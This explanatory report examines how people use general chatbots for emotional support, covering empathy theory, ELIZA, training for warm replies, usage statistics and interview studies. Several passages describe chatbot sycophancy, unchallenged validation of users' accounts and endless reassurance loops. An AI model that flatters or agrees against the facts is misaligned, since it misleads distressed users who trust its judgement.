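# Emotional support from general-purpose chatbots: empathetic but shallow replies, and the appeal of a listener that does not judge

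## General chatbots as listeners: the background

General-purpose chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies sell for any task, from rewriting a letter to planning a trip. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Many users now tell them their troubles, although the companies did not design them to comfort people. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. In this report, emotional support use means turning to a chatbot for comfort, to be heard, or for help with feelings and relationships, without professional supervision.

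In an invented example, a woman snaps at her sister in front of everyone at the sister's birthday dinner and leaves early. It is almost midnight and she does not want to wake a friend, so she opens the chatbot she uses for work emails and types that she ruined the evening and is a terrible person. Within seconds, the chatbot replies that this sounds painful, that anyone can lose patience after a long week, although she had not mentioned her week, and that one sharp remark does not make her a terrible person. It makes some suggestions, including a short apology in the morning, which it offers to draft. She feels better and goes to bed, but the chatbot has not asked what her sister had said or whether this happens at every family dinner.

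How common is it to seek emotional support from a general-purpose chatbot, and how do people drift into it with a tool they opened for something else? Why do generic replies seem so good to the people who read them, often better than what another person would have written? And how much does it help a user not to be judged, if that also means she isn't asked a question she would have found useful?

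### Assistants, companions and therapy programs

General chatbots are often confused with two other kinds of product. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a relationship with a persona, as a friend or a partner. Therapy programs and wellness apps, such as Woebot, aim to help with stress, low mood or anxiety. They typically guide the user through set coping strategies, prompts for reflection, or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) contrast these structured programs with the open-ended conversation of a general model, where the user decides what to talk about and when to stop.

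Sources differ on whether companion chatbots count as general-purpose. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) sorts products by whether they were built for mental health, so it lists Character.AI with ChatGPT. The Jed Foundation's response to the advisory, *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, explicitly includes companion AI in its general-purpose group. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by their relational purpose, though it describes the two as overlapping in use and increasingly running on the same technology.

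The second boundary, between general chatbots and companion apps, is the more useful one here because their users may well differ in how lonely they were to begin with. Someone who downloads a companion app is looking for company, while the woman in the example wanted help with emails. The line between general chatbots and therapy programs matters because good results from therapy programs do not carry over to general chatbots. The American Psychological Association noted in November 2025 that the studies suggesting benefits had tested purpose-built tools, and that research on general chatbots for mental health had used methods too weak for strong conclusions.

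### Empathy and feeling heard

Psychologists have trouble agreeing on what empathy is. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. Davis and several coauthors complain of a "jingle fallacy", in which people take different things to be the same because they share a name. People arguing over whether a chatbot "has empathy" can easily make this mistake, with one side talking about understanding and the other about care.

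Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, separate three parts:

- Taking a perspective (cognitive empathy): recognising and understanding what another person feels.
- Sharing a feeling (emotional empathy): resonating with the other person's emotion while still knowing whose emotion it is.
- Wanting to help (motivational empathy): concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

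If the woman had phoned a friend, the friend might have worked out that she was more ashamed than angry, shared her distress, and cared enough to stay on the line past midnight. A person can do one of these without the others. Rubin and colleagues expected AI to do well at taking a perspective, at least in the basic sense of recognising an emotion, but denied that current systems share feelings or care about anyone. Most studies of chatbot replies measure perceived empathy, meaning how understanding and caring a reply seems to its reader, and do not try to settle whether the chatbot feels or cares.

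Feeling heard is the speaker's sense of being understood, validated and valued, while empathy is the listener's response. *Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) drew on research about couples, health care, workplaces, law and communication to identify five components. The speaker needs voice, the chance to say what they want, and needs to perceive attention, empathy and respect in the listener. Respect here includes not being judged for what they say or who they are. The fifth component is common ground, the sense that "we understand each other". In surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American adults, the components formed a single overall feeling, which eight questions were enough to measure.

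The list was written for conversations between people, but it is also useful for looking at a chatbot. Voice is easy to provide, since the user can type anything at any length. Attention seems easy too. Roos and colleagues cite research in which people online mistook a lack of instant feedback for a lack of interest, and a chatbot answers at once. Common ground looks harder. It builds up in steps, as the speaker presents something, the listener shows how they have understood it, and the speaker confirms or corrects that understanding. A reply that would fit almost anyone gives the speaker very little to correct. Such a reply may be long and kind, but it is shallow in the sense that matters for the later comparisons, because it asks little about the person's situation and makes little use of it.

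### Rogers's conditions for a helpful listener

Much of the vocabulary for supportive listening goes back to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy. Rogers held that the relationship between therapist and client brings about change, more than the therapist's expertise does. Three of Rogers's conditions describe the listener:

- Empathy: the therapist deeply understands the client's experience as the client lives it.
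- Unconditional positive regard: the therapist accepts and values the client without judgement.
- Genuineness, or congruence: what the therapist expresses matches what the therapist actually experiences.

Positive regard means accepting the person, which does not require approving of what they did. A Rogerian therapist could accept the woman fully without telling her that the remark at dinner was fine.

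A chatbot can readily produce the wording of empathy ("That sounds painful") and of positive regard ("You are not a terrible person"). Another of Rogers's conditions also favours the chatbot because it concerns the client, who has to perceive the therapist as empathic, accepting and genuine. In a book chapter summarised by UCSB Technology Management, a department of the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fares Ahmad and Nelson Phillips assess AI against each of Rogers's conditions. They rate it highly for positive regard and for how clients perceive it, but warn that unconditional support can extend to harmful plans.

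People disagree about whether AI can meet the condition of genuineness. Ahmad and Phillips offer two readings. If the condition requires an inner state that matches the words, an AI without inner states cannot meet it. If it means being consistent and transparent towards the user, AI may even have an advantage, since it does not burn out. Users were similarly divided in *The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who had used chatbots for mental health support. Some saw the consistency of the replies as a form of transparency. Others found the replies impersonal and distrusted the chatbots because nobody could hold them to account.

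The consistency reading seems to replace Rogers's condition more than satisfy it, since even a recorded message is perfectly consistent. Still, the mismatch depends partly on wording. "That sounds painful" describes the evening and can be true whoever or whatever wrote it, while "I feel so sad for you" describes the writer. Ahmad and Phillips make a broadly similar recommendation, that supportive AI stop pretending to be human.

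Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, would not accept that as enough. Kreitmair defines recognition as freely regarding another person as someone whose reasons count, and argues that a chatbot can offer only "as-if recognition" because it has no consciousness and cannot choose whether to recognize someone. But this argument is about clinical care and rests on what patients may rightly expect of a clinic. It is less clear that anyone expects recognition from a general-purpose chatbot they also use for tasks like drafting emails.

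The claim that AI has no relevant inner states now needs qualification. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. But a system can represent sadness without being sad, so the finding does not show that the model meets Rogers's condition.

### ELIZA, the first imitation

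*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that imitated a Rogerian therapist in typed conversations. The program scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts and rules for reassembling the parts into a reply. If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or used a reply it had built from an earlier sentence.

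In one of Weizenbaum's illustrations, a rule turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. "I am very unhappy these days" becomes "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", which could pass for concern. The same rule would have turned the woman's "I am a terrible person" into "How long have you been a terrible person?"

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because one party in a psychiatric interview may act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. That assumption protects what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". The speaker then credits the listener with background knowledge and insight, all of which the speaker has supplied.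 This was apparently enough to make ELIZA feel like a confidant. According to the title of IEEE Spectrum's history of the program, people demanded privacy to confide in it.

ELIZA shows that a simple program can make someone feel heard, but its manner was nearly the opposite of a modern chatbot's. Eleven of the fifteen replies in Weizenbaum's sample conversation are questions, and only one offers sympathy. ELIZA relied on questions because it had no information to offer. By contrast, the chatbot's reply about the birthday dinner is full of sympathy and advice but asks nothing about what happened.

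### Why training favours warm, agreeable replies

*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of dialogue systems for mental health published between 2020 and May 2024. The earlier systems were specialised models with explicit mechanisms for empathy; one from 2020 mimicked the speaker's emotion. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers increasingly started from general-purpose models, whose ordinary training had already made their replies warm.

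That training has two main stages. In the first, a company has the model repeatedly predict the next word across an enormous quantity of human writing. People comfort and advise one another in a good deal of that writing, so the model learns what usually follows when someone describes a breakup or a quarrel. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton likens the result to a contest at a livestock fair in 1906. Hundreds of visitors guessed an animal's weight, most of them badly, but the average of their guesses was remarkably close. Thornton argues that a model similarly smooths off the sharp edges of individual human responses. This plausibly explains why the replies are so rarely clumsy. It may also help explain why they are so seldom specific, because averaging loses the details of individual people's lives.

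A chatbot trained only to predict text would reproduce some of the cruel and useless things people write to each other, so a second stage of training uses human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company trains a separate model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher with that model. Companies also use ratings from other AI models and feedback from users. The rater is not the person in trouble, typically judges the reply soon after reading it, and does not find out whether it helped. A warm and complete answer therefore tends to look good, while a question can seem unfinished and a challenge can seem rude. Each of these preferences may be slight, but training combines a very large number of them.

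The American Psychological Association describes the models behind these chatbots as typically "trained to be agreeable" and warns about sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the user wants but the facts don't support. This tendency is not inevitable, because the people who rate replies during training can follow instructions to reward good questions or honest disagreement.

### How to read the effect sizes

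Studies in this field report many of their results as one of two statistics. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose readers rate replies for empathy from 1 to 7. AI replies average 5.0, human replies average 4.5, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary around their average, is 1.0. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives a d of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two sets of ratings overlap considerably. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. When the same people rate both kinds of reply, some researchers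 instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's ratings, which can give a quite different d for the same data.

An odds ratio compares how likely a yes-or-no outcome is in two situations. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Suppose 60 of 100 people with an embarrassing problem choose to tell an AI instead of a person, and 40 of 100 people with an ordinary problem do the same. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for the embarrassing problem and 40/60, or about 0.67, for the ordinary one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that embarrassment made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it made people less likely to choose the AI. In this example, people with the embarrassing problem are 1.5 times as likely to choose the AI (60% versus 40%),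 even though the odds ratio is 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

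## How often people bring their feelings to general chatbots

Company records suggest that only 2 or 3% of chats with general chatbots concern the user's feelings or relationships. In surveys, though, between a tenth and a third of people say they have used a chatbot for this. Much of the gap arises because the companies count chats rather than people.

### What Claude's users talked about

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), the most detailed count of chats, classed 131,484 of about 4.5 million conversations, or 2.9%, as "affective". The conversations were a random sample from free and Pro accounts over thirteen days in April 2025. To protect privacy, Anthropic used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read and label them. The model first filtered out conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a blog post, a translation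 or a cover letter. It then gave each remaining conversation one or more labels: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay, sexual roleplay or "other". Anthropic counted a conversation as affective if it had any label besides "other", but excluded roleplay in which the user had sent fewer than four messages.

Most of these conversations were for interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it.

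The 2.9% is only a rough measure of emotional support use. It includes coaching on job-search strategy and some counselling chats in which mental health professionals wanted help with clinical paperwork. The filters also probably removed some real cases. If the woman from the birthday dinner had typed her confession underneath a day of work emails, the model might have classified the whole conversation as content production. In a separate check reported in Anthropic's *Appendix* to the study (2025), 14% of the conversations that seemed emotionally significant fell outside the affective categories. Many of those were about medical questions, dreams or poems.

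Labelling errors matter too, because affective chats are rare. People who checked 100 conversations by hand agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84% of the time. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary chat in a hundred as affective, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 2.9%. The choice of category can change the figure just as much. When Anthropic looked at requests for personal guidance in 2026, the share was 6%.

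People who wanted advice were often at a turning point, such as a change of career or trouble in a romantic relationship. Those who wanted companionship tended to bring heavier problems, including persistent loneliness, existential dread and difficulty forming connections. In conversations with fifty or more messages from the user, people worked through trauma and workplace conflicts, and also discussed whether AI is conscious.

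Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching chats occasionally turned into companionship, though people had not started them for that reason. It gives no figure for how often this happened.

### Pushback and changes in tone

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Anthropic counted any point at which Claude refused a request or challenged something the user had said. Claude usually did so for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice or spoke of harming themselves. It also pushed back when people asked for a diagnosis. So it probably disputed users' accounts of ordinary quarrels even less often than the 10% figure suggests. The labels don't record how often those accounts deserved a challenge, so we can't tell from them whether Claude pushed back too rarely.

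Users' wording also became slightly more positive on average during coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations, though the most common result was no change. In conversations with at least six user messages, the model rated the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

This is weak evidence that the conversations helped. People usually begin with the problem, so their first messages are likely to sound worse than their last, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. If the woman starts with "I'm a terrible person" and finishes with "ok, send me the draft", her wording has moved from negative to neutral whether or not she feels better. The model also had instructions to rate only the emotion expressed and ignore the subject. It was supposed to rate one example in those instructions, "I feel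 such peace thinking about death", as positive. The calculation also leaves out anyone who gave up after two or three useless replies, and nobody asked the people who stayed how they felt the next day.

The ratings are better evidence against the fear that chatbots commonly draw people into a downward spiral, because large falls in tone within a conversation were uncommon. But Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, so the ratings would not show a slow decline over weeks of separate chats.

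### ChatGPT, and the claim that therapy is the top use

The share looks similar on ChatGPT, which has far more users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, who analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. A model sorted messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9% of messages, or nearly 50 million a day based on the paper's figures for total traffic.

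A message about feelings can fall outside that category. For example, "How do I apologise to my sister?" might well count as how-to advice. OpenAI also reports that 11% of use was "expressing", where the user was neither asking for something nor getting a task done. This includes play as well as personal reflection, so it is not a better estimate of emotional support.

The working paper also reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of that growth came from existing users, whose non-work share rose the longer they had been on the platform. The great majority of the extra messages were not about feelings, but a person who already asks the chatbot about recipes and train times finds it easier to turn to it on a bad evening than someone who has only used it for spreadsheets.

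All this seems to contradict a Harvard Business Review article from April 2025, which put therapy and companionship at the top of its list of uses for generative AI. But the list came from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora, and few people post about routine uses such as shortening an email. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 chats are about feelings, and that people post about one in 20 of those but only one in 2,000 of the others. The forum would then have ten posts about feelings and roughly five about everything else, so 2% of chats would produce two thirds of the posts.

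Forums are more useful for showing what people find worth discussing, and how that changes. Newsday describes a study by Jessica Dai, a doctoral student at Berkeley, of three years of Reddit conversations about AI. After ChatGPT's launch, people mostly asked basic questions about how to use it, but posts about what Dai calls "emotional engagement" then increased steadily. More people may have begun to confide in chatbots, but they may also have become more willing to admit it, or ordinary uses may have stopped seeming worth a post.

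### What the surveys asked

Several surveys since late 2025 have asked adults about this directly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has the plainest question. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked about advice on personal matters, which need not be emotional. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports an Elon University survey whose questions Washington Post journalists helped write. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere, covers seven countries. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, and Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, both reported on an Israeli study from the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*.

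| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults; 20% of chatbot users |
| YouGov | 1,082 Americans, April 2026, each asked about 15 tasks | Using AI to "get advice on a personal matter" | 25% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in the past six months, from entertainment to romantic chat | 27% |
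| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 4,641 people in the US and six European countries, November 2025 | Having used a chatbot for emotional support, including managing stress and personal reflection | 29% |
| Israeli study (Blizovsky) | 584 people who use AI | Turning to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping | 29% of AI users |

The Elon figure of 27% is the easiest to misread because it includes people who used a chatbot only for entertainment. One of the seven qualifying uses was "to amuse or entertain themselves", and two thirds of the people who qualified had done that. Of those who qualified, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their mind, or about 9% of all the internet users in the sample (0.27 × 0.32). An overlapping group of 38% had asked for personal advice, or about 10% of the sample. These figures are close to Pew's.

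Yet half of the people who qualified also agreed with the statement "I use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings", while 32% of the same group ticked the box about feelings on the same day. The box referred to the past six months and the statement had no time limit, and people may also find it easier to agree with a ready-made sentence.

The Association for Psychological Science's figure of nearly a quarter of American adults covers mental health advice as well as emotional support, and that advice includes plain requests for information, such as how long an antidepressant takes to work. A more cautious estimate for emotional support alone is one American adult in ten. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of American adults use chatbots, so this estimate amounts to about one chatbot user in five.

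Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*, the seven-country survey, describes its participants as coming from "several European countries", but 585 of them were American. The share who had used a chatbot for support ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom. Each country's sample had between 184 and 200 users, but the number of non-users ranged from 128 to 750. Recruitment seems to have continued until each country had about 200 users. If so, the countries where few people use chatbots for support contributed the most respondents and pulled the overall figure down. A simple average of the seven national rates is about 33%. The British sample was also very young, with 45% aged 25 to 34 compared with 12% of the French sample, so the 59% is not a reliable estimate for Britain as a whole.

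Amat-Lefort and colleagues also invited users to paste in their most recent message seeking emotional support, and 731 responded. Only 267 of the responses were about wellbeing or relationships, while 158 were about productivity or general knowledge, 93 were about physical health, and 213 were mostly filler or refusals. Some people who say they use a chatbot for emotional support evidently use the term broadly.

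### How 2% of chats and 30% of people can both be true

Even when survey questions are careful, the share of people who talk about their feelings with a chatbot will usually be much larger than the share of chats that include such talk. If 1,000 people each have 25 chats a month, and 300 of them talk about their feelings in two of those chats while the rest never do, then 30% of users confide in the chatbot. But only 600 of the 25,000 chats in the company's records, or 2.4%, include such talk.

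If everyone chats about equally often, the relation is:

share of chats = share of users who confide × share of their chats in which they do

In the example this is 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024. Survey questions with the word "ever" widen the gap further, because someone who confided in a chatbot once last winter still answers yes but doesn't appear in this month's records. The Claude and ChatGPT figures are also from 2025, while most of the surveys are from 2026, when more people may have had the habit.

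The same 2.4% could also come from a small number of heavy users, which would be much more worrying. If only 30 of the 1,000 people confided, but each did so in 20 of their 25 conversations, the company would again count 600. Anthropic checked for this and found at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. This rules out a handful of people producing most of the sample, but it does not show that each person confided only once. A random sample includes only some of a person's chats, so someone who confided in ten might appear once or not at all.

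Among users in the seven-country survey, 34% sought support occasionally and about 32% did so weekly.

### Who confides, and whom else they tell

Use differs most clearly by age. In the seven-country survey, 58% of users were between 25 and 44, compared with 21% of non-users. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that the share among adults under 30 was twice the national figure. The share was higher still in a survey published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026, in which 34% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had used chatbots this way at some point and 27% had in the past month.

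In the Elon survey, men and women discussed their feelings with AI at similar rates. More men than women met the survey's definition of a companion user (30% against 24%), largely because more men used AI for entertainment. Among companion users, women were more likely to have discussed their feelings (37% against 28%). Multiplying these percentages gives about 9% of all women and 8% of all men. Amat-Lefort and colleagues also found no significant gender difference in use.

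The researchers found that users placed themselves higher on the social ladder and had more education than non-users. Leiden University reports "higher incomes", but the survey asked where people felt they stood in society, not what they earned. The researchers had expected AI to make support more accessible to everyone, and suggest that better-off people may take up new technology sooner.

In the Israeli study, 47% of the AI users who reported severe distress had turned to AI for support, compared with 29% of the whole sample. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether using AI made anyone's distress better or worse.

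Estimates for teenagers vary widely. In early 2025, researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought help from generative AI when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". More than one in eight had, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), published in JAMA Pediatrics, later put the share using chatbots for mental health advice at a fifth. But in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% used them for mental health support, according to Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*. The English students were younger on average than McBain's sample. The wording probably matters as well, since a fourteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT about a falling-out with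 a friend may not think of it as "mental health support".

Most of the evidence suggests that people use chatbots alongside other sources of help. Nearly all of the English students who used one were also getting help from friends, family or services, though about two thirds still wanted more support. In the American study in JAMA Pediatrics, young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for it (odds ratio 1.89, after adjusting for other differences). For example, if 18% of those who had not done so used a chatbot, that ratio would put use at roughly 29% among those who had.

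Kim (2026), writing for iNews24, reports a poll that asked 1,110 young job seekers in South Korea where they would first take a worry. Friends came first at 31%, followed by generative AI at 26%, family at 18% and partners at 13%. Only 4% chose a professional counsellor. Job seekers on a recruitment site are hardly typical of the country, but they do have worries that are awkward to share with parents.

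In the Elon survey, 59% of those who qualified would rather talk with friends or family than with AI, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. People with less social contact were more likely to prefer AI, with 23% of the least sociable third or so of respondents choosing it, compared with 4% of the most sociable. The less sociable were also somewhat more likely to have discussed their feelings with a chatbot (39% against 30%). Perhaps people with fewer friends turn to chatbots instead, or perhaps people who find conversation difficult prefer chatbots because they make it easier.

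## What regular users say in interviews and diaries

People who regularly confide in chatbots often describe them as a refuge but also complain about them as listeners. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports both reactions. Steven Siddals interviewed nineteen people in eight countries for the study early in 2024. Each had had at least three conversations of twenty minutes or more with a chatbot about their mental health. Several used ChatGPT, but most used Pi, which its maker was then offering to consumers for emotional support, so the study falls somewhere between research on general assistants and research on companion apps.

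The researchers grouped the interviews under four themes:

- "Emotional sanctuary": a majority found the chatbot understanding, patient and non-judgemental, always available, and expecting nothing in return.
- "Insightful guidance": most valued its advice, especially on relationships. One said it had made sense of a husband's behaviour.
- "Joy of connection": a majority enjoyed the conversations, and several felt less alone.
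- "The AI therapist?": most compared the chatbot with human therapy, and many thought it could not match human empathy.

A majority also complained that replies were irrelevant, were too long, or gave advice before they felt heard. "They always jump to the solution," said one man, who had tried chatbots more than fifty times and found them no help with intense emotions. Most had run into safety features that responded to strong feelings with a scripted warning or a referral to a professional, which some took as a rejection. A majority wished the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

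Someone can be sure that a listener won't think less of them and still not feel understood. Of the five components of feeling heard that Roos and colleagues identified, these users got plenty of voice and respect, but they complained mostly about attention and common ground.

### Why nearly all regular users call it helpful

*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 ChatGPT users in 29 countries in April 2024, though 38% lived in South Africa. Many of these regular users sought support infrequently. About 38% turned to ChatGPT for support a couple of times a month and 36% less than once a month, while only 6% did so almost every day or more.

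The users wanted to calm anxiety or lift a low mood, get through breakups and quarrels, learn about mental health conditions, vent, find out whether their feelings were normal, take better care of themselves, or make a hard decision. Afterwards, many felt relieved or grateful, others felt disappointed, and a few felt lonelier than before.

When users were asked how helpful ChatGPT was, 37% answered "very helpful", 36% "helpful" and 26% "a little helpful", the weakest of the three favourable options. Only one person chose "not helpful at all", the single unfavourable option. The survey also excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice. If 1,000 people tried it and half found it useless and gave up after the second attempt, a survey of the other 500 would find that it helped nearly everyone.

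The interviews may also miss people for whom the technology did not work, as the researchers acknowledge. Siddals recruited participants partly through a forum for Pi users and did not pay them.

Online forums include more dissatisfied people, because someone who has given up on chatbots can still post about them. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) used language models to label 5,126 posts about AI from 47 mental health communities on Reddit. The models classed 59% of the posts as describing AI as useful and 12% as describing it as not useful, so about one in six of the posts with an opinion were unfavourable. This share doesn't measure how often chatbots fail, because forum posts under-represent ordinary experiences and some of these posts concern companion apps. About 30% of the posts came from people asking for advice or for others' experiences, who may never have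 used AI this way. This matters because *The ChatGPT Effect* (Lee, Rheu and Zhuang, 2025) found, in a smaller set of Reddit posts, that people with and without experience of AI discuss its benefits and drawbacks differently.

The reasons people give are more informative than the ratings. Users in the survey by Luo and colleagues praised the speed and quality of the information, the validation, and being able to say things without burdening anyone. One young man whose father had died felt cared for by ChatGPT and opened up more because he did not feel like a burden, even though he sensed there was no real human behind the messages.

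Users who complained said the replies were cold, repetitive or too generic, but they kept using the chatbot. One woman got "a very general response, not personalized to me and my problem". She then asked ChatGPT to play a therapist, and the answers were still obvious.

Some users also felt ashamed. "I felt like a loser," wrote a 23-year-old who had turned to an AI instead of a person. Luo and colleagues suggest that AI may help people avoid the stigma of seeking help but create a new stigma about seeking it from AI. Although the chatbot does not judge them, these users expect other people to judge them for using it and may keep their use secret.

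### What people do in these conversations

Users commonly vent to chatbots when nobody else is available. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people who opened a chatbot during a panic attack at two in the morning, with no friends awake to call, and others who were bored, lonely or worn down by daily stress. A Reddit user in the study by Huang and colleagues saw a therapist only every month or two and used AI to vent in between.

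Part of the relief may come from typing rather than from the reply. "It was helpful to type it all out," wrote a participant in *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), a study of 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. A paper diary might give some of the same relief, but many users clearly want a reply.

People also use chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. A participant in a survey by Sentio, a counselling and therapist-training organisation, asked AI how to say something sensitive to people they cared about. A participant in a study by Volpato and colleagues talked with their partner using a method the chatbot had taught them, and reported that things improved.

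Rehearsal can also become a substitute for the conversation. One person Siddals interviewed had cut off contact with her family and asked ChatGPT to play her father. She asked the simulated father to forgive her, and it did so warmly. She knew her real father never would, and said she just wanted to experience it. That may have comforted her, but it would be poor preparation for an actual phone call. If the woman from the birthday dinner practised her apology this way, the chatbot would have only her description of her sister to work from, and might play someone much more forgiving than her real sister.

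A third use is to check whether a reaction is reasonable. People ask "is this normal?" or, as one woman in the ChatGPT survey put it, "Was I overreacting with the whole situation?" A friend who was there could answer from memory, but the chatbot has to rely on the user's account. Unless it asks what the other person said or did, its answer can only be as fair as that account.

Seeking reassurance can itself be a problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe health anxiety, who may feel better for an hour after being told that everything is fine and then need to ask again. Aghakhani and Rezapour found many complaints of such "reassurance loops" among posts about seeking reassurance. A chatbot can keep answering long after a friend would have tired of the question and perhaps pointed out the pattern.

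People also use chatbots to sort out their feelings before they talk to someone. One interviewee used Pi to prepare for therapy sessions and said it had made opening up to people easier. A diary participant wrote that Claude "helps me organize my thoughts better". Volpato and colleagues identified a small group who wrote a few long messages, as they might in a journal. Others sent many short messages back and forth, and a third group sent one or two short ones, as if using a search engine. A survey would count all of these as emotional support, although they are quite different activities.

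### How users come to trust a chatbot

For two weeks, 24 participants in a study by Volpato and colleagues filled in a diary after each supportive conversation with a chatbot, producing 92 entries. They also gave interviews and uploaded 75 transcripts, so the researchers could compare what people said about their chatbots with what the chatbots had written. Most participants were young and lived in the United Kingdom, and the study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. The researchers counted how many participants raised each theme.

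Half of the participants remembered starting with doubts or with a sense that AI was inevitable. One recalled thinking "It's a robot" and wondering why they should share feelings with it. Nine had begun discussing emotional topics after using the chatbot for other things, one of them "accidentally" and another almost as a joke. Eleven then tested the chatbot's information, for example by comparing it with what a doctor had told them. Seventeen learned to shape the replies by adding background, correcting the tone or rewriting their instructions. Eleven eventually used it out of habit or felt close to it. One of them described automatically picking up the phone and starting to type, as "an emotional dump".

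The shaping stage is the hardest to evaluate. One participant felt "unseen" by Claude's replies, rewrote the prompt, and reported feeling validated in the next diary entry. The new prompt may have made the replies more attentive, but it may also have made them more to the participant's liking, which would feel much the same to the participant. Volpato and colleagues warn that customising a chatbot can create familiarity, which resembles trust but gives no assurance that the advice is sound.

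The transcripts confirm the old complaint that chatbot replies are too long. The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' averaged 38, and some participants found the long lists of advice overwhelming. There is less support for the complaint about unwanted advice, since eleven of the twelve people who received personalised advice had asked for it.

The transcripts also show that chatbots do sometimes ask users about themselves. The chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of the 75 conversations, but not in the other 33. When one participant mentioned feeling low, the chatbot asked whether anything in particular was behind it, and then what a usual day looked like. Three participants had looked for apps or prompts that would make the AI respond like a psychotherapist, and 82 of the 95 replies they received contained personal questions. The woman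 at midnight probably wouldn't think to look for such an app or prompt.

### What users overrate

Luo, Ghosh and colleagues analysed Reddit posts in an earlier study, *Shaping ChatGPT into my Digital Therapist*, and described users' views of AI as positive and sometimes idealised. Users saw it as objective, empathic, effective and free from negativity. Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care?*, an article about the same research, attributes the appeal to the way AI combines a therapist's warmth and feedback with a machine's constant availability and large capacity.

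Users are partly right to see a chatbot as an ideal supporter. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired, impatient or distracted, and it has no needs of its own. A user can raise the same family problem repeatedly without annoying it, and it won't turn the conversation to its own troubles. Users are mistaken when they infer from this that it has other virtues.

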